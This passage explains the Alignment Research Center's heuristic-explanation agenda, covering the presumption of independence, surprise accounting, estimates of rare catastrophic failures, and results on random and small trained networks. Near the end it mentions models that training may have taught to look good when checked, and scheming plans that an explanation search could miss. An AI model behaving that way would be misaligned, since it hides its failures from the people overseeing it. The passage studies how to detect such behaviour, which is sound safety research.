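ARC supported the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, and that it is hard to prove they don't interact. ARC proposes assuming by default that there is no hidden pattern, and revising the estimate whenever somebody finds one. People reason this way when they guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

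Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the basic step. If nothing is known about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, the default estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

ARC reports that, for the models that pick the largest number, this kind of reasoning gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

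The approach could make very rare failures measurable. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is one in $10^{18}$, and estimating it takes about 3 million samples, compared with about $10^{18}$ for direct sampling.

Butler and Finelli warned against the same assumption when engineers made it about separate versions of a program. ARC answers that the independence should come from an analysis of the network. If the analysis missed something, the estimate could be badly wrong. For example, if each of the other two conditions had a 10% chance of occurring once the first had, independently of each other, the true risk would be one in 100 million, or ten billion times the estimate.

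ARC judges an explanation by adding two kinds of surprise, measured in bits. One is how many details the explanation has to specify, and the other is how unlikely the behaviour would still be if the explanation were true. In its example, a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs lowers the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, and the last gate needs only one of them to be true. This takes 23 bits to specify and fully accounts for the behaviour, so the total is 23.

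So far the method works best on random networks. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computing. With the computing needed for about 5,700 samples, these versions could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within about 30%. Wu and colleagues warn that their methods have good guarantees only for random networks. On small trained language models, Wu and Hilton got better results by searching for triggers.

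ARC wants methods that never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, because training may have taught a model to look good when checked. It plans to develop them by watching a model during training and recording each pattern as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether the search for explanations would detect scheming, since a hidden plan may have no effect on the performance being explained.

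A heuristic estimate could be direct evidence in a safety case only if the method had a good record on trained models with known failure rates, including models built to fool it. No such record exists yet. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.
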